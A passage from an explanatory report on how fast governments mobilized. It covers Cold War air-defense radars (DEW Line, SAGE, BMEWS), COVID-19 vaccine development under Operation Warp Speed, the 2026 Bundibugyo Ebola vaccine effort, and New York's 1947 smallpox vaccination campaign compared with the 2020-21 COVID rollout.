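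The Air Force had started the study but opposed its main recommendation. According to Air Defense Command's official history, *The DEW Line 1946-1964*, Air Force leaders believed that the best protection was the threat of retaliation by Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. They feared that a radar line would take money from SAC, doubted that the equipment would work in the Arctic, and compared the plan to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. In November 1952 Rand agreed that it was too soon to build the line, and advised first improving the country's existing radar and proving that Arctic stations could communicate with the south.

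According to Lincoln Laboratory's history, the Defense Department approved the line in 1952 and told the Air Force to start at once. The military histories describe a much longer argument. In December 1952 the Air Force hired Western Electric, a telephone equipment maker, to build only an experimental section. The newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop began advocating for the line in early 1953, and that July a Defense Department committee supported the scientists. President Eisenhower formally approved the line in February 1954, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Defense Department.

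Experiments during the delay gave the builders a head start. The Air Force's objections had been reasonable in 1952. Waters points out in *Space Heritage* that solar disturbances often cut off ordinary long-distance radio in the Arctic, and that similar radar sites farther south needed several hundred people each. During the argument, engineers showed that they could bounce radio signals off the atmosphere in a way that solar disturbances did not disrupt. They also developed a radar that sounded an alarm when an aircraft appeared, so that fewer than 20 people could run a typical station.

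Western Electric won the full contract in December 1954, and the line was ready for handover on 31 July 1957, about 32 months later. It had 57 stations across 3,000 miles. Ships could get through the ice for only a few weeks each summer, so the first crews often arrived by ski plane and cleared a small landing strip. A cargo plane then brought in a tractor, which cut a 6,000-foot runway for heavy transports. Workers assembled the stations from prefabricated rooms. Air Defense Command thought such a project would normally have taken twice as long. Aircraft accidents during construction killed 25 people.

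The line was not fully ready when it was handed over in July 1957. At one stage, up to 98 percent of its messages reached the command center in Colorado garbled. Engineers had mostly fixed this by the end of 1958. In a test that year, the main radars detected all 73 flights that crossed part of the line, and the command centers properly received reports of 71.

A second type of radar, meant to detect low-flying aircraft between the main stations, did much worse. It missed about a fifth of known crossings and sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, so operators stopped trusting it. In 1962 Air Defense Command admitted that this radar had "virtually no operational usefulness". The Air Force closed 28 stations in July 1963, leaving 29. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the line's lifetime cost at about $7 billion in 2004 dollars.

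### Missiles, and fifteen minutes of warning

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, could fly from the Soviet Union to the United States in 33 to 46 minutes. In June 1955, as construction crews were starting on the DEW Line, air defense planners proposed three northern radar sites to detect such missiles. They expected the Soviet Union to have ICBMs, perhaps in the early 1960s. The Air Force shelved the plan because it would cost $1.3 billion, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, another official history.

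The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, less than two months after the Air Force took over the DEW Line. A rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a warhead to America. By 7 November the Air Force had written a requirement for what became the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Congress funded the first site, at Thule in Greenland, in January 1958, and in May the defense secretary authorized construction there and in Alaska.

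The antennas at Thule, each larger than a football field, sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A rising missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, allowing a computer to calculate its speed and direction. Because a missile's path depends mainly on gravity once its engines stop, the computer could then predict its landing point to within about 300 miles. The system would give at least 15 minutes of warning.

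Thule began operating on 1 October 1960, 29 months after the authorization. To save money, the Air Force had left out the separate tracking radars that would have helped reject false alarms. On 5 October the rising moon set off the highest level of alert. Staff in Colorado treated it as a false alarm because the computer had predicted no impacts, and engineers later stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. The Alaskan site followed in September 1961. The English site followed in September 1963, after delays from 53 labor strikes and bad weather. The three sites cost about $895 million.

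BMEWS gave SAC's bombers a chance to take off before a missile landed, though it could not stop the missile. In the early 1960s SAC kept half of its B-52s ready to leave within 15 minutes. Wainstein and colleagues report that up to 14 percent of the alert aircraft could take off within eight minutes at SAC's normal state of readiness, and up to 43 percent at a higher one. The Soviet Union could also get around the radars, for example by firing from submarines. Near the end of the Second World War, British operators had likewise used Chain Home to detect launches of Germany's V-2 missiles, which no fighter could intercept.

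### Why Britain was quicker

The table applies the report's three clocks to each system. It counts the 1934 RAF exercises, the Soviet atomic test and the 1955 missile-radar proposal as the first credible warnings. The DEW Line's coverage time ends on the date its communications became reliable.

| | Chain Home | DEW Line | SAGE | BMEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Summer 1934 | September 1949 | September 1949 | June 1955 |
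| Decision to act at scale | December 1935 | February 1954 | January 1954 | May 1958 |
| First working deployment | March 1937 | July 1957 | July 1958 | October 1960 |
| Recognition time | About 17 months | 53 months | 52 months | 35 months |
| Build time | 15 months | 41 months | 54 months | 29 months |
| Coverage time | 30 months | About 17 months | About 5 years | 35 months |
| Total | About 5 years | About 9 years | About 14 years | About 8 years |

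Much of the difference came from how quickly the people in charge recognized the value of new defenses. Both air forces preferred bombers to defenses, but in Britain the Daventry test convinced the official who controlled the research money, and he later commanded the fighters that used the radar. In the United States, outside scientists had to persuade an Air Force that saw their plan as a threat to its main mission. The US government also took almost three years to fund missile warning, and did so only after Sputnik frightened it into acting.

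Britain built its radar quickly in large part because Watson-Watt was willing to accept an imperfect design, but he also had an easier job. Britain needed only about 20 stations along one coast, and people could do the calculations. It could also win without stopping every raid, because losses wore the Luftwaffe down over several weeks. A single bomber with a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so SAGE's designers had good reason to want something better than a third-best system. The United States did build rougher defenses in the meantime, including Lashup and the Pinetree Line, a chain of about 30 radars near the Canadian border that was fully operational in 1954.

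Britain was also lucky in when Germany attacked. Chain Home had been complete for less than a year and a half when the Luftwaffe attacked in the summer of 1940, and the Germans were still using the kind of aircraft the system was designed to find. If war had come during the Munich crisis in 1938, the RAF would have had only part of the chain.

### Were SAGE and the DEW Line wasted?

By 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered large parts of the bomber-warning system "either obsolete or of marginal value to our overall defense". He reasoned that the Soviet Union would attack with missiles first, so the explosions would give warning long before the bombers arrived. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* also says SAGE was of questionable value by the time it was fully operational. John Jacobs, a senior SAGE engineer quoted in I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #9*, remembered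 the project as "an engineer's dream", in which people put more effort into technical problems than into asking what the finished system would be worth.

But the Soviet Union still had bombers after Sputnik. Chicago Boyz's blog post *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse* argues that SAGE was still useful because the Soviet Union needed time to build and deploy missiles. American intelligence had predicted 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, which was far too high. The Soviet force grew much larger only later, reaching an estimated 1,424 launchers at the end of 1971, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chapter Four*. Some SAGE sites stayed in service until 1982, and the DEW Line operated until its replacement took over completely in 1993. Air Force Magazine's *The Rise of Air Defense* (1999) reports that American fighters were still intercepting Russian bombers near Iceland in 1999.

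The DEW Line could not warn of missiles, but it made a combined attack harder to plan. If Soviet bombers crossed the line before the missiles landed, the United States would get hours of warning and could launch its own bombers. If they crossed afterward, they would arrive hours after the missiles, when any surviving fighters were ready for them. McNamara's argument does not account for this, because the bombers might have come first if nobody had been watching for them. His argument does suggest that a smaller line would have been enough, and the Air Force reached much the same conclusion when it closed half the stations.

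The benefits to computing were large. The magnetic memory developed for Whirlwind became standard in nearly all computers until 1974, and the SAGE contract helped turn IBM into the world's largest computer maker. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar 2018) traces most of the Air Force's nearly two dozen later command systems back to SAGE. These benefits do less to justify the $8 billion than they seem to, because the new memory was working in August 1953, before IBM received its first production contract. The government could have had that invention by paying only for the research, although IBM's experience of building dozens of large machines did depend on the production orders.

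Whether the spending was a mistake depends on what planners knew when they approved it. In early 1954 they had good reason to fear bombers. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, and intelligence predicted that it would have fast jet bombers by the late 1950s. Both systems were meant to be ready for those bombers, and the DEW Line was. Forrestal had worried that better radar, rather than missiles, would soon make any radar he bought out of date. His caution left the country with Lashup when the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

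By June 1955 the Air Force's own planners expected ICBMs within about five to ten years, while the first SAGE center was still three years from opening. The best time to reconsider the air defense program was probably 1956. Wainstein and colleagues explain that the new defenses had cost fairly little in 1954 and 1955 because most were still in development. When the Pentagon began to sign contracts for the equipment in 1956, it saw the full cost and cut nearly every part of the program. But it made those cuts to save money, and had already shelved the missile-warning radar for the same reason. If it had considered which threat would arrive first, it might have kept the DEW Line, built fewer SAGE centers and started BMEWS two years earlier.

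The projects the Air Force started after Sputnik are harder to justify. In July 1958 it began work on four more bomber-warning stations across Greenland, which did not open until August 1961. By then the station at Thule, also in Greenland, was already scanning for missiles. The Air Force had also planned better radars for the rest of the DEW Line, but it canceled them in January 1960 when money ran short.

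## How did COVID-19 vaccines go from genetic sequence to authorization in under a year?

The scientists who designed the first COVID-19 vaccines could start from existing inventions, whereas SAGE's engineers had to develop a new computer memory and write the largest program of their day under government pressure to hurry. Researchers in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech 336 days later, on 11 December, and one from Moderna a week after that. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

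### Eleven months, step by step

Companies normally develop a vaccine one step at a time, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains. They test candidates in cells and animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials check safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials involve up to a few hundred people and phase 3 trials up to many thousands, to find out whether the vaccine prevents disease. Each phase costs more than the last, so companies prefer to study the results of one before paying for the next.

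The table sets Moderna's dates beside rough textbook durations, which vary a great deal from one vaccine to another.

| Step | Usual time | Moderna in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and animal tests before the first human dose | Several years | 66 days, to 16 March |
| First human dose to start of phase 3 | 2 to 4 years | 19 weeks, to 27 July |
| Start of phase 3 to first efficacy result | 1 to 4 years | 16 weeks, to 16 November |
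| Regulator's review | About a year for a full license | 18 days for emergency use, to 18 December |

The US government started Operation Warp Speed, its program to speed up vaccines, on 15 May. If the published sequence was the first credible warning and Warp Speed was the decision to act at scale, recognition took four months and build time was another seven, ending with the first vaccinations outside trials on 14 December. But much of the building took place during those first four months, since Moderna had settled on its design by 13 January and was testing it in people two months before the program existed.

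### The research that came first

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions that cells follow to make proteins. In the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, tiny particles of fat carry mRNA for the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. The recipient's cells make the spike protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. To target a different virus, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the rest. The manufacturer also never has to grow the virus, which GAO cites as an advantage for both speed and safety.

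Scientists had spent decades getting mRNA vaccines to work. *How Did We Get Here* traces this work to 1961, when researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris discovered mRNA. A Harvard team made it artificially in 1982, and French scientists produced the first mRNA vaccines in 1993. One obstacle was that injected mRNA caused strong inflammation. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change to the mRNA largely prevented this.

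The spike protein changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and antibodies that recognize only the later shape are poor at stopping the virus. By 2017, scientists studying MERS, a related and much deadlier coronavirus, had found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with stiffer ones held it in its original shape. When the sequence of the COVID-19 virus appeared, they could make the same two changes to its spike within days, and both Pfizer and Moderna used these changes in their vaccines.

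This head start probably saved several years, more than anything the government did in 2020. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that tried to make an mRNA vaccine but did not succeed quickly. All three had the same sequence, but BioNTech and Moderna had already done years of research and human trials. Three companies is a small sample, and they also differed in how much government help they got. Still, all six companies in Operation Warp Speed told GAO that earlier experience with their technology had helped with key steps. One had already run more than ten animal safety studies on vaccines of the same type and decided it did not need separate ones for COVID-19.

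### What companies did at the same time

At least half of the six companies started human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the trials or relied on data from similar vaccines. Every company that reached phase 3 by January 2021 had begun it while its phase 1 trial was still running.

Much of the usual delay between trial phases comes from meetings and analysis. One company told GAO that it might usually take six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3. In 2020 the review took three weeks, which saved about five months without reducing the number of volunteers in the trials.

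One company saved time by not looking for the smallest dose that worked. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that was most likely to protect them, and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary while doses were scarce.

The FDA also used its power to authorize an unlicensed product in an emergency. A normal license application includes at least six months of safety data on everyone in the study, but for emergency use the FDA accepted a median of two months after the last dose. GAO notes that most side effects appear within about six weeks, so the shorter period still covered the time when they were most likely. Pfizer received its full license on 23 August 2021, so emergency authorization brought its vaccine into use about eight months earlier, though the FDA might have licensed it faster if it had had no other option.

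### Waiting for people to fall ill

Nobody could speed up the central measurement in phase 3. Half the volunteers receive the vaccine and half a placebo, and then researchers wait for some of them to catch the disease in ordinary life. With groups of equal size, the vaccine's efficacy is roughly

1 − (cases among the vaccinated / cases in the placebo group).

Moderna's vaccine had an efficacy of 94.1 percent in a trial of 30,420 participants, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. The vaccinated group had 11 cases, about 94 percent fewer than the 185 in the placebo group.

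Moderna planned its final analysis for 151 cases, nearly all of which would come from the placebo group if the vaccine worked. If 0.5 percent of the 15,000 people in that group fall ill each month, the trial records 75 cases a month and needs about two months. If only 0.1 percent fall ill, it needs about ten. A company can shorten the wait by recruiting more people, but the course of the epidemic matters just as much. The American wave of autumn 2020 made the trials faster. Moderna had planned its first analysis for 53 cases and already had 95 when it took place.

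Some scientists wanted to avoid the wait by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which could have shown within weeks whether a vaccine worked in healthy young adults. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that the results would reveal little about the elderly. Authorization also depended on safety data, because half the participants had to be observed for two months after their second dose. A person who joined Moderna's trial on its first day, 27 July, received a second dose four weeks later and completed the two months in late October. Infecting volunteers could have brought authorization forward by several weeks, but authorization in the summer would also have required the FDA to accept much less evidence on safety.

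### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Pentagon ran Operation Warp Speed together. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna managed its operations. The program aimed to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021.

Officials considered four vaccine technologies and announced support for six candidates that used three of them. A candidate needed promising early data, a realistic chance of entering phase 3 between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could deliver more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

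HHS contributed scientists, and the Pentagon contributed contracting and logistics staff. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), teams from both met with every company daily in the fall of 2020 to find out what was delaying it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, helped find trial sites and volunteers. The Pentagon delivered protective equipment to the sites and installed trailers at those that ran out of room. Contracting officials said that direct access to senior leaders had taken months off the usual process. Two companies said that, at least at first, they had to report the same information to several agencies and could not always tell who was in charge.

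The government also used flexible agreements that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. These let officials negotiate quickly with companies that had never worked for the government, but they made the spending harder to track. GAO found that agencies had not accurately recorded all the money they committed this way.

### Buying doses before anyone knew they worked

Most companies would not normally build a production line for a vaccine that might fail. In 2020 the U.S. government took on much of that risk. Between March and November it awarded about $12.8 billion to develop, make or buy an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. By the end of September 2021, it had committed at least $29.8 billion to the program.

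Because of this at-risk investment, doses were ready to ship as soon as the FDA authorized them. Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. Moderna received its production contract in August 2020, so if the government had waited until authorization in December to place the order, those doses might have come at least four months later. The 63.7 million doses were still only about a fifth of the 300 million the program had set out to produce, although that goal included no firm date for the full amount.

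Slow deliveries of supplies were one reason. A factory told GAO it was waiting four to 12 weeks for items that had once shipped within a week. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make suppliers fill its orders first, as it did for the MRAP, and by December 2020 officials had rated 18 supply contracts this way. For that factory, a rating could have saved at most 11 weeks on any one item. But a priority rating doesn't create more filters or glass vials, as American officials had discovered with copper in 1941. The program's handbook called the act "not a miracle solution", because plants that filled vials with COVID-19 vaccine had less capacity for other life-saving medicines. To add capacity, the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw plant expansions, the State Department hurried visas for foreign engineers, and the program asked the Pentagon to lend 16 quality control staff to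 two factories.

### Why six candidates were better than one

Backing several candidates makes a long delay less likely, though it doesn't make any of them faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each candidate has an independent 30 percent chance of working on time. With one candidate, the chance of having nothing is 70 percent. With six, it is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 percent. The real candidates were not independent, since all six targeted the same spike protein, but using different technologies reduced the chance that one flaw would make them all fail.

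The doses in the table are those the government had ordered for domestic use by October 2021.

| Company | Technology | Doses ordered | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 600 million | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 500 million | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Modified cold virus | 100 million | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Purified protein | 100 million | July 2022 |
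| AstraZeneca | Modified cold virus | 300 million | Never |
| Sanofi and GSK | Purified protein | 100 million | Never |

Of the 1.7 billion doses the United States ordered, 500 million were of vaccines that still had no American authorization in January 2022. Some of these vaccines were useful elsewhere. Britain authorized AstraZeneca's in December 2020, and it became one of the most widely used in the world. The United States also did not pay the full price of its orders, because the contracts let it stop the work and pay only for what was already done.

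Of the three vaccine technologies, only purified protein had a record in licensed vaccines, including those against hepatitis B and tetanus, yet it arrived last. If officials had supported only this proven method, the United States might have waited until July 2022, 19 months longer, for its first vaccine.

### How much of the speed did the program cause?

Pfizer's vaccine is the main reason to doubt that Operation Warp Speed was essential, because it came first and the program paid nothing for its development. Pfizer could afford its own trials, and BioNTech had a grant from the German government. The American contract, signed in July 2020, promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. The government owed nothing until the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered doses.

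Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, depended much more on public money. HHS awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development, and in August the Pentagon added a $1.2 billion production contract for 100 million doses. Moderna received that money in stages as it met milestones, without waiting for authorization. The contract also promised an extra $3 a dose, or about $300 million, if the vaccine was authorized by 31 January 2021, and Moderna beat that date by six weeks. NIH scientists had also helped design the vaccine.

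HHS made its first awards to Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi in March and April, before Operation Warp Speed began, and GAO counts them as part of the program only for convenience. The program itself contributed mostly to manufacturing, coordination and the later trials.

Without American public money, the United States would probably still have had an authorized vaccine in December 2020, but far fewer doses of it. Pfizer and Moderna were each due to deliver 100 million doses to the government by the end of March 2021, so losing Moderna would have halved the early supply. Public support also helped Pfizer. A guaranteed buyer made it safer for the company to expand production, its contract carried a priority rating, and its vaccine used the stabilized spike protein that publicly funded scientists had developed.

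The government may have asked for too little in return for its funding. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, describes the anger at Moderna's plan to raise the vaccine's price by nearly 400 percent after taxpayers had put billions into it, and wants the government to set conditions when it pays for research. In 2020, officials could have demanded a limit on later prices, but Moderna might have bargained for longer, and even a few weeks' delay would have mattered a great deal.

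### What the speed was worth

Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ widely. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that they prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide by December 2021, or 19.8 million when using excess deaths to correct for poor reporting. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) put the figure at about 2.5 million over nearly four years.

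Much of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about a world without vaccines. Watson's team modeled the virus's spread and assumed that people and governments would not have become more careful as deaths rose. They probably would have, so the highest figures look too high. The lower estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions about infection rates, death rates and vaccine protection. Even 2.5 million lives saved would make this one of the most valuable emergency mobilizations on record.

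Castillo, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* that adding enough capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year would complete widespread vaccination over four months sooner. They valued the benefit of each added course of vaccine at $576 to $989, while governments were paying $6 to $40. Spread over four months, the total benefit is very roughly $150 billion to $250 billion for every month gained, several times what the United States spent on the entire program. This supports spending much more on factories at the start. By early 2021, though, suppliers were already months behind, so part of any new money would only have raised the price of scarce materials.

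### What has happened to the capacity since

The American government has since withdrawn from much of this work. In May 2025 HHS canceled Moderna's nearly $600 million contract to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced it was ending 22 more mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It allowed a few late-stage contracts to finish but said it would start no new mRNA vaccine projects under the agency that funds emergency medicines. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reports a similar retreat at the NIH institute for infectious diseases.

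Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk.

Protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, and new variants weakened it further, so Kennedy has a point about infection. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and his argument doesn't address speed. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one alternative, but manufacturers make those by growing the virus, a step that all six Warp Speed candidates avoided. The government could have looked for longer-lasting vaccines and kept mRNA for the first months of an emergency.

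### The 100-day goal meets an outbreak

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Moderna's phase 3 trial alone took 112 days to give its first result. To meet the goal, regulators would have to rely on quicker evidence, such as blood tests of the immune response combined with earlier trials of similar vaccines.

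An outbreak in 2026 tested the goal. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola with no approved vaccine. CEPI signed its first development contracts within two weeks, and the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of an Oxford University vaccine for the first trials. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that researchers gave volunteers the first doses 80 days after the first reported case. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, that step took more than twice as long, although work on a vaccine had already begun.

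Although Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, they acknowledge that the goal was missed. On day 100 no vaccine had been approved, and CEPI still needed $128 million for the later trials. An efficacy trial started in October with Ervebo, the existing vaccine against the Zaire virus. In early November WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced that expert groups had recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo. The Oxford vaccine entered the trial on 30 November. By then DR Congo had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

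That first injection came 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Moderna also took 199 days to get from the published coronavirus sequence to the start of its phase 3 trial. The two counts start from different events, and it is harder to run a trial amid a poorly tracked Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo than in American clinics. But six years of preparation had not made this part of the process any faster. Laboratory work was already quick in 2020, and Lurie and Kelland now ask for trial sites that are ready to open, immediate funding and regulators who can keep pace.

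Manufacturing went better. The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine by the time it entered the efficacy trial, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The vaccine uses the same technology as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which the United States never authorized. A CEPI program partly funded by the US State Department pays for the second candidate, an mRNA vaccine from Moderna. In September 2026, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's next five-year plan, which starts in 2027. That is less than a hundredth of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by its second autumn.

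## How quickly can vaccines reach a whole population?

The United States had an authorized COVID-19 vaccine seven months after Operation Warp Speed began, but it took almost eight more months to fully vaccinate half of Americans. A country can be fast at either developing a vaccine or giving it to people and slow at the other. New York City already had a smallpox vaccine when the disease arrived in 1947, and it reported vaccinating more than six million people in about a month. Officials and journalists often cited that campaign in early 2021, when the COVID-19 rollout was going badly.

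### The smallpox outbreak of 1947

Eugene Le Bar, a businessman from Maine, brought smallpox to New York on a bus from Mexico. The disease killed 20 to 30 percent of the people who caught it. Most of the dates below come from Marshall's *The Last Mass Vaccine Campaign in New York City* and Sepkowitz's *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited* (2004), and those of Le Bar's hospital stay come from The Daily Beast's *The Panic of 1947*.

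| Date in 1947 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Le Bar arrives in New York |
| 5 March | He enters Bellevue Hospital with a rash |
| 8 March | Doctors move him to Willard Parker, the city's hospital for communicable diseases |
| 10 March | He dies, and nobody suspects smallpox |
| 21 and 27 March | Two people who had been in Willard Parker with him fall ill |
| 28 March | Doctors tentatively diagnose smallpox |
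| 4 April | Laboratory tests confirm it, and the city urges people to get vaccinated |
| 11 April | The city reports 600,000 vaccinations in the first week |
| 13 April | News of a second death reaches the front page, and the mayor appeals to all 7.8 million residents |
| 15 April | Investigators trace every known case to one source |
| 16 April | The city runs out of vaccine |
| 17 April | More than a million doses arrive, and 500,000 people get one |
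| 24 April | The city declares the outbreak over |
| 3 May | The last clinic closes |

Doctors took almost a month to recognize the first case. Le Bar's childhood vaccination scar made smallpox seem unlikely. He also had the hemorrhagic form, which accounts for only about 5 percent of cases, according to The Common Reader's *Smallpox*. Israel Weinstein, the city's health commissioner, said in an interview reprinted as *New York City’s Smallpox Scare* (2021) that few New York doctors had ever seen smallpox.

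Recognition took 30 days counting from the day Le Bar entered the hospital, but only a week from the first tentative diagnosis. Build time was close to zero because the city already had vaccine in stock. According to the city's running totals, half of all residents had received a dose by 22 April, so coverage time was 18 days.

### Where the doses and helpers came from

The city started with about half a million doses. The Forward reports that Weinstein got another 250,000 from a naval depot in Brooklyn and 780,000 from military bases in California and Missouri. The country's seven manufacturers promised about two million more but were slow to deliver. Of the 1.2 million doses the city had distributed when it ran out on 16 April, almost 800,000 came from the Army and Navy, 400,000 from the city's own laboratories, and only 42,000 from private laboratories. Police had to disperse a crowd of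 several hundred people outside one vaccination station.

The city opened 179 vaccination sites, according to Hollander, in places like schools, hospitals and police stations. Red Cross volunteers and off-duty police and firefighters helped to run them. So did air raid wardens, whose network still existed from the Second World War and which the city could use without the state's permission. Doctors were harder to recruit, and few volunteered when the city offered $8 for a three-hour session.

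### Did the city really vaccinate six million people?

The official total is 6.35 million people vaccinated. Weinstein wrote in an article published later in 1947, which Hollander quotes, that the city had vaccinated more than five million of them within two weeks of the mayor's appeal. Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues accept the official total in *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (2004) and put the peak at 500,000 to 1 million vaccinations a day from 17 to 21 April.

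Sepkowitz doubts it, because the daily figures in The New York Times add up to only about 2.5 million. On 21 April the paper gave a running total of 3.45 million. The next day it reported 200,000 more vaccinations but a new total of 4.4 million, which is 750,000 too high. He suggests that someone may have added the columns incorrectly.

The supply of doses also points to a lower total. Marshall's list adds up to roughly three million doses, less than half of what the city would have needed. But her list may leave out later deliveries, and the newspaper's daily figures may have missed people vaccinated by private doctors. The true number is probably between the two totals, but nobody has established where.

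### What the campaign prevented, and the harm it did

Twelve people caught smallpox, and two of them died. Weinstein compared this with the city's 1901 epidemic, which killed 410 people. He calculated that at the 1901 rates, the city's larger 1947 population would have had 4,310 cases and 902 deaths.

Mass vaccination probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. Health workers had also traced and vaccinated people who had been near each patient, a method called ring vaccination. By 15 April investigators thought that this had very likely stopped the outbreak. The city had distributed only 1.2 million doses by then, so if the official total is right, it gave more than four-fifths of its vaccinations afterward. These later vaccinations were mainly insurance against a missed case, because Weinstein could not be sure that his staff had found every contact. In radio talks summarized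 in WNYC's *Smallpox in New York City* (2000), he compared the outbreak to a small fire with flammable material around it.

Weinstein's later report attributed three deaths to complications of the vaccine: a man whose vaccination site became infected, and two infants with eczema who caught the vaccine virus from people around them. Smallpox killed two people. Weinstein had earlier dismissed as "poppycock" a rumor that the vaccine had killed more people than the disease, and said that as far as his department knew, it had not made anyone dangerously ill. By the later count the rumor was right, although the comparison ignores anyone whom smallpox would have killed without the campaign.

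Thorpe and colleagues looked for a less obvious harm, cardiac deaths. In 2003, two of the first 29,584 American civilians to receive the same vaccine had died of heart attacks, which caused alarm. At that rate, six million vaccinations would have caused about 400 deaths. They compared New York's death certificates from the spring of 1947 with those from 1946 and 1948 and found no increase in cardiac deaths. Their method could detect a rise of 5 percent, or about 77 deaths in the two weeks of greatest risk. Even if the city vaccinated only 2.5 million people, the 2003 rate would have produced about 170 deaths, which they would probably have detected.

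### December 2020: doses waiting in freezers

In November 2020, Health Secretary Alex Azar said that 40 million COVID-19 vaccine doses would be available by the end of the year, according to American Oversight. That was enough to give 20 million people the two doses they each needed. The government then spoke of giving 20 million people a first dose by the end of December. As that date approached, a spokesman described the goal as allocating 20 million first doses, with deliveries to follow, NBC Connecticut reported.

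Vaccinations began on 14 December. In its last count of the year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 12.4 million doses distributed and 2.8 million people vaccinated (UPI, 2020). The government had delivered 62 percent of the first doses it had promised, and clinics had used less than a quarter of what they received. Late reporting made the gap look somewhat worse than it was. Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020) cites a slightly higher tally by Bloomberg, and by 2 January the CDC's own count had reached 4.2 million (Young, 2021).

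Logistics were the limit at this stage. Michigan Public (2020) reported that officials blamed snowstorms, holidays and inexperience. Storage made the work harder, because Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine at first had to stay at about −70 degrees Celsius, in freezers that few pharmacies or doctors owned. In 1947, by contrast, Weinstein hoped that drugstores would stock smallpox vaccine.

Who ran the program may also have mattered. New York's governor gave hospital systems most of the responsibility for vaccination, although counties already had plans for mass clinics. In City & State's *Why can’t NYC vaccinate like it’s 1947?* (2021), Pascal James Imperato, a former city health commissioner, argued that this was a mistake because hospitals treat the sick while health departments control epidemics. He was defending his old profession, but New York City had used only a quarter of its doses by early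 January, so a vaccine shortage wasn't holding it back.

### From a shortage of doses to a shortage of takers

Clinics soon got faster but then ran short of vaccine. Deliveries in late January 2021 came to 8.6 million doses a week, enough for at most 1.2 million vaccinations a day, according to a White House briefing transcribed by Roll Call (2021). GAO found that state and local officials often did not know how many doses they would get or when, which made it hard to book appointments or hire staff. In March, states still called supply the greatest barrier, according to McDermott+'s (2021) summary of a House hearing.

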